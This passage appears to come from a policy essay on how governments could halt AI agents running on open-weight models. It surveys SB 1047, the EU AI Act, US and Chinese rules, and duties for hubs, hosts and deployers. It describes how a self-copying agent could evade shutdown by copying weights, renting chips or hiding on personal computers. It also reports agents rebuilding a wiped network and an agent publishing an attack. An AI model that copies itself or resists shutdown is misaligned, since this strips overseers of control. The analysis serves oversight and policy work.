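In all these cases, someone who finds and shuts down the agent's machines can halt it, at least until a person restarts it. This would no longer work if the agent could obtain other computers and copy its model weights to them. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation, which also includes adjusting to attempts at shutdown. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that if someone released a catastrophically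 dangerous system with these abilities, shutting it down "could prove extraordinarily difficult".

An agent that can copy itself would be hard to halt, mainly because authorities would have to find every running copy, and any copy they missed could make more. Halting the agent would be nearly as hard as recalling the model.

The search is harder because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a single small cluster, which governments may not be monitoring. The weights are also quick to copy. Those of the top open models come to about a terabyte, and even K3's larger files would take only about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

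An agent built on an open-weight model might not have to copy the weights. It could download them from a hub, or send its requests to a provider that already runs the model. It would then need to copy only its own program, instructions and passwords, which take up far less space. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights or keep using a service where the developer could block it.

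Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme countermeasures, including disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded against the pulses. They would also do enormous damage to everyone else.

This argument is about future systems, and Barnett accepts that some self-copying agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. Existing agents can recover from some disruptions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test, agents built a new communication network within two days after researchers accidentally wiped the old one.

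A self-copying agent would still need computers. If each copy ran its own K3 on rented chips at the 2023 price, a hundred copies would cost $96,000 a day. The agent would have to earn or steal that money, or break into other people's machines, whose owners might notice that their chips were busy. Copies that shared an inference provider would cost much less, but the provider could cut them all off at once if it recognised them.

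A smaller model could spread through personal computers, as ordinary malware does. It would need less computing power than a larger model and be easier to hide, but for now it would probably be less capable. Any copy that attacked someone would risk revealing its address, and copies that stayed hidden to avoid this would do less harm in the meantime.

Governments can influence the supply of chips more directly than any other constraint on such an agent. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, where authorities could find them and check what they are running. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so unmonitored hardware may eventually be enough to keep such an agent running.

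## What can regulators require, and of whom?

A government can regulate an open-weight model before its release, or afterwards through the hubs that distribute it, the hosts that run it and the people who deploy agents built on it. Few laws deal with stopping a system at any of these points. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

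### Before release

Only a pre-release rule can prevent a model from spreading. Before release, the developer has every copy unless someone has stolen one, so the government needs only that developer's cooperation. Such a rule doesn't affect agents already running on published models. It also binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction, so an American licence requirement would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

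In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models before their release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and, where the developer controlled them, the model itself and all its derivatives. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so this condition applied to them too. A developer would have had to be able to switch off its own service, but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

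Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might later delete. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered such objections by pointing out that the duty did not cover models outside the developer's control. He had amended the bill in June to make this explicit, and the final text supports his claim.

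Critics had a better argument against the bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to prevent their models and derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Developers also could not release a model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. A developer that publishes weights can't supervise what others make from them, so critics expected the largest companies to stop publishing them.

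The bill's supporters replied that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, and that anyone who spent over $10 million on extensive fine-tuning would take over responsibility for the result. The original developer would still have been responsible for cheap modifications, including the removal of a model's safety training, which costs little. The bill would probably have discouraged some open releases. Whether that counts against it depends on how dangerous those models would have been.

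Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to Perez, the state AI laws passed since then require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

### The European Union's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model qualifies for this exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, without limiting use to research or requiring a separate commercial licence. K3 would probably not qualify, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

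The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft, whatever the licence. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars uses far less computing power than that.

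The Act's duties start at different times:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, including human oversight by deployers |
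| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to the last two dates. Deployers' duties for the listed uses would otherwise have started in August 2026.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

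The Act doesn't say what recalling a model means once people have downloaded the weights. It defines recall only for AI systems, as any measure "aiming to achieve" their return, or to take them out of service or disable their use. If the same definition applied to models, a developer could perhaps comply by closing its own service, removing its downloads, notifying the hosts it knows about and asking everyone else to delete their copies.

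This would leave many copies in use and would stop only the agents whose hosts or deployers complied. Users who complied would have to move their products to another model, perhaps at short notice.

### The American testing framework and China's draft controls

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models for up to 30 days before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported in August that the resulting framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempted American open-weight models. According to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either.

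Nobody can undo the release of an open model, so this exemption is hard to defend if testing is meant to catch dangerous models in time.

Officials soon reconsidered. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models in its AI testing once they reached frontier-level capabilities. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a summary of the same WIRED report, put that level at Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and said the change was expected within months. Some officials worried that businesses would avoid open models the government hadn't approved, which would discourage American companies from making them. They also recognised that a 30-day test could slow development.

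As of early December 2026, outsiders can't tell whether the change has taken effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) listed what the framework covers among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the framework was still secret.

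On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

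K3 would presumably be exempt, because Moonshot has already published it. A more capable successor might need a licence before release if it used a listed technology. China could then hold back a future model it considered dangerous, but the controls would not affect agents running on K3.

Even when the government approves a model, licensing makes legitimate users wait for it and may prevent them from downloading it anonymously. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about domestic misuse. In the United States, developers might challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing regime should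 include First Amendment protections regardless.

### At the hub

A rule requiring a hub to take down a model can slow the model's spread, but takedowns are a poor response to an emergency because they don't stop agents that are already running.

European law already gives hubs some reason to respond to complaints. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly. This applies to model weights only if another law makes them illegal to distribute. The Act also rules out a general duty to monitor what users store, so a government couldn't use it to make a hub search every upload for altered copies of a model.

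A takedown would mostly inconvenience people who use the hub openly. Researchers would lose an easy way to get the exact version others had tested, and small companies would lose the documentation as well as the files. Security teams that had not saved a copy would lose access to the model, while criminals who had saved one would still have it.

Regulators could instead target versions that people have altered to remove safeguards. This would leave the original model available to most users, but it would still affect some defenders, who may need a model that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack.

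### At the host

Rules for hosts can help stop a running agent if it runs on someone else's computers. In an early attempt at this, SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This was separate from the developer's shutdown duty, and it covered only customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

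That threshold would have excluded almost every agent. Twenty chips of the kind in the 2023 cost estimate can hold K3, but at full speed they would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. Covering agents would require a far lower threshold, so hosts would have to collect identity details from many more ordinary customers, including people who chose open weights for privacy.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints after a model is published, and hosts may be one of them. For an open model, the most promising chokepoints are probably the companies that run it for others and the chips it needs.

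Applying export law to hosts raises some legal problems. American export rules generally exclude information that is already public. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a January 2025 rule on the weights of the most advanced models did not control open-weight ones, and the Commerce Department abandoned that rule a few months later. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from someone abroad. If this counts as an export, Commerce could perhaps require licences from American hosts that serve open models to foreigners. If not, controls on hardware look more useful.

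The Trump administration issued rules in November 2026 that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rules like these could make it harder for someone in China to run a large model on rented American chips. They are less relevant to an American freelancer with an account at an American cloud company.

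Washington has also considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, a proposal that Lawfare, a website on national security law, discussed in September 2026. Liability would give American hosts a strong reason to drop K3. The programmer's agent would then lose its inference provider, as would every lawful K3 customer. But the programmer could move the agent to a foreign host or an American open-weight model, because liability would depend on the model's origin rather than on the break-ins.

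Another option was to blacklist Chinese developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding these companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list mainly restricts what others can supply to the named companies, so a listing would not clearly prevent Americans from using weights that are already public. Large hosts might still drop the weights out of caution.

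In the same Lawfare article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models through distillation. In mid-November officials were still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions. Host liability and a blacklist therefore still appear to be proposals as of early December 2026.

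A more precise rule would require a host to cut off a particular customer after receiving credible evidence of an attack. This could stop the programmer's agent without taking K3 away from everyone else. The host would need time to check the evidence, though, or attackers could use false reports to shut down competitors.

### At the deployer

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require deployers to assign competent people to oversee a system, to monitor how it works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. The system must let the people overseeing it interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

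These duties could help with an agent that screens job applicants. If it began rejecting everyone over 50, someone at the company would have the job of noticing and the authority to stop it. The company would pay for that person's time and lose some of the savings it expected from automation.

The freelance programmer's agent would probably fall outside the rules, because looking for software flaws and emailing companies are not listed as high-risk uses. A government could extend the oversight duty to any agent that can spend money or access other people's systems. That would cover many harmless agents too, so a small firm with an agent that handles invoices might reasonably have a lighter duty than a bank.

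The United States is considering a much weaker requirement. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that officials had discussed making companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to disclose that its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure might persuade some companies to change models, but it wouldn't help anyone halt an agent.

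Existing criminal law is more useful against deployers who intend harm. The June executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Prosecutors still have to find the offenders, and an arrest doesn't by itself stop an agent that is running unattended.

### When nobody can find the deployer

Perez argues that lawmakers should settle in advance who can order an agent stopped and what evidence they need. He describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts railway station, where a man lay trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button. The man died ten days later. An agent's off-switch can go unused in the same way if each company assumes that someone else will use it.

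He mainly proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where this is possible, emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure layer, and an enforceable right for supervisors and independent evaluators to access evidence. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

These proposals could work against an anonymous deployer whose agent uses the services of identifiable companies. An order to a host can specify a machine or an account without naming the person behind it. American courts have issued similar orders. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A federal judge ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 domains that the network used.

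A court could have issued such orders in the MJ Rathbun case too, but probably not within the eight hours the agent took to publish its attack. An agency with emergency powers might act faster, but only if it had staff who could assess a report immediately and knew whom to contact at each company.

The approach fails if the deployer runs the model at home and hides the connection. The duty to maintain an off-switch then falls on the person who is hiding, and no hosting company has logs to hand over. Until officials find the house, they must rely on other companies to close the agent's accounts, and the agent's targets may have to do some work by hand again.

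Emergency powers can also harm legitimate users. A host might shut down the wrong machine, or interrupt an agent that has made a payment but not yet recorded it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The same requirement would be sensible for anyone ordering a stop.

Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may resume. The US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. A law that allows stops within hours should also require the authority to give its reasons, preserve the logs and offer a quick appeal, so that a customer cut off by mistake can get back to work.
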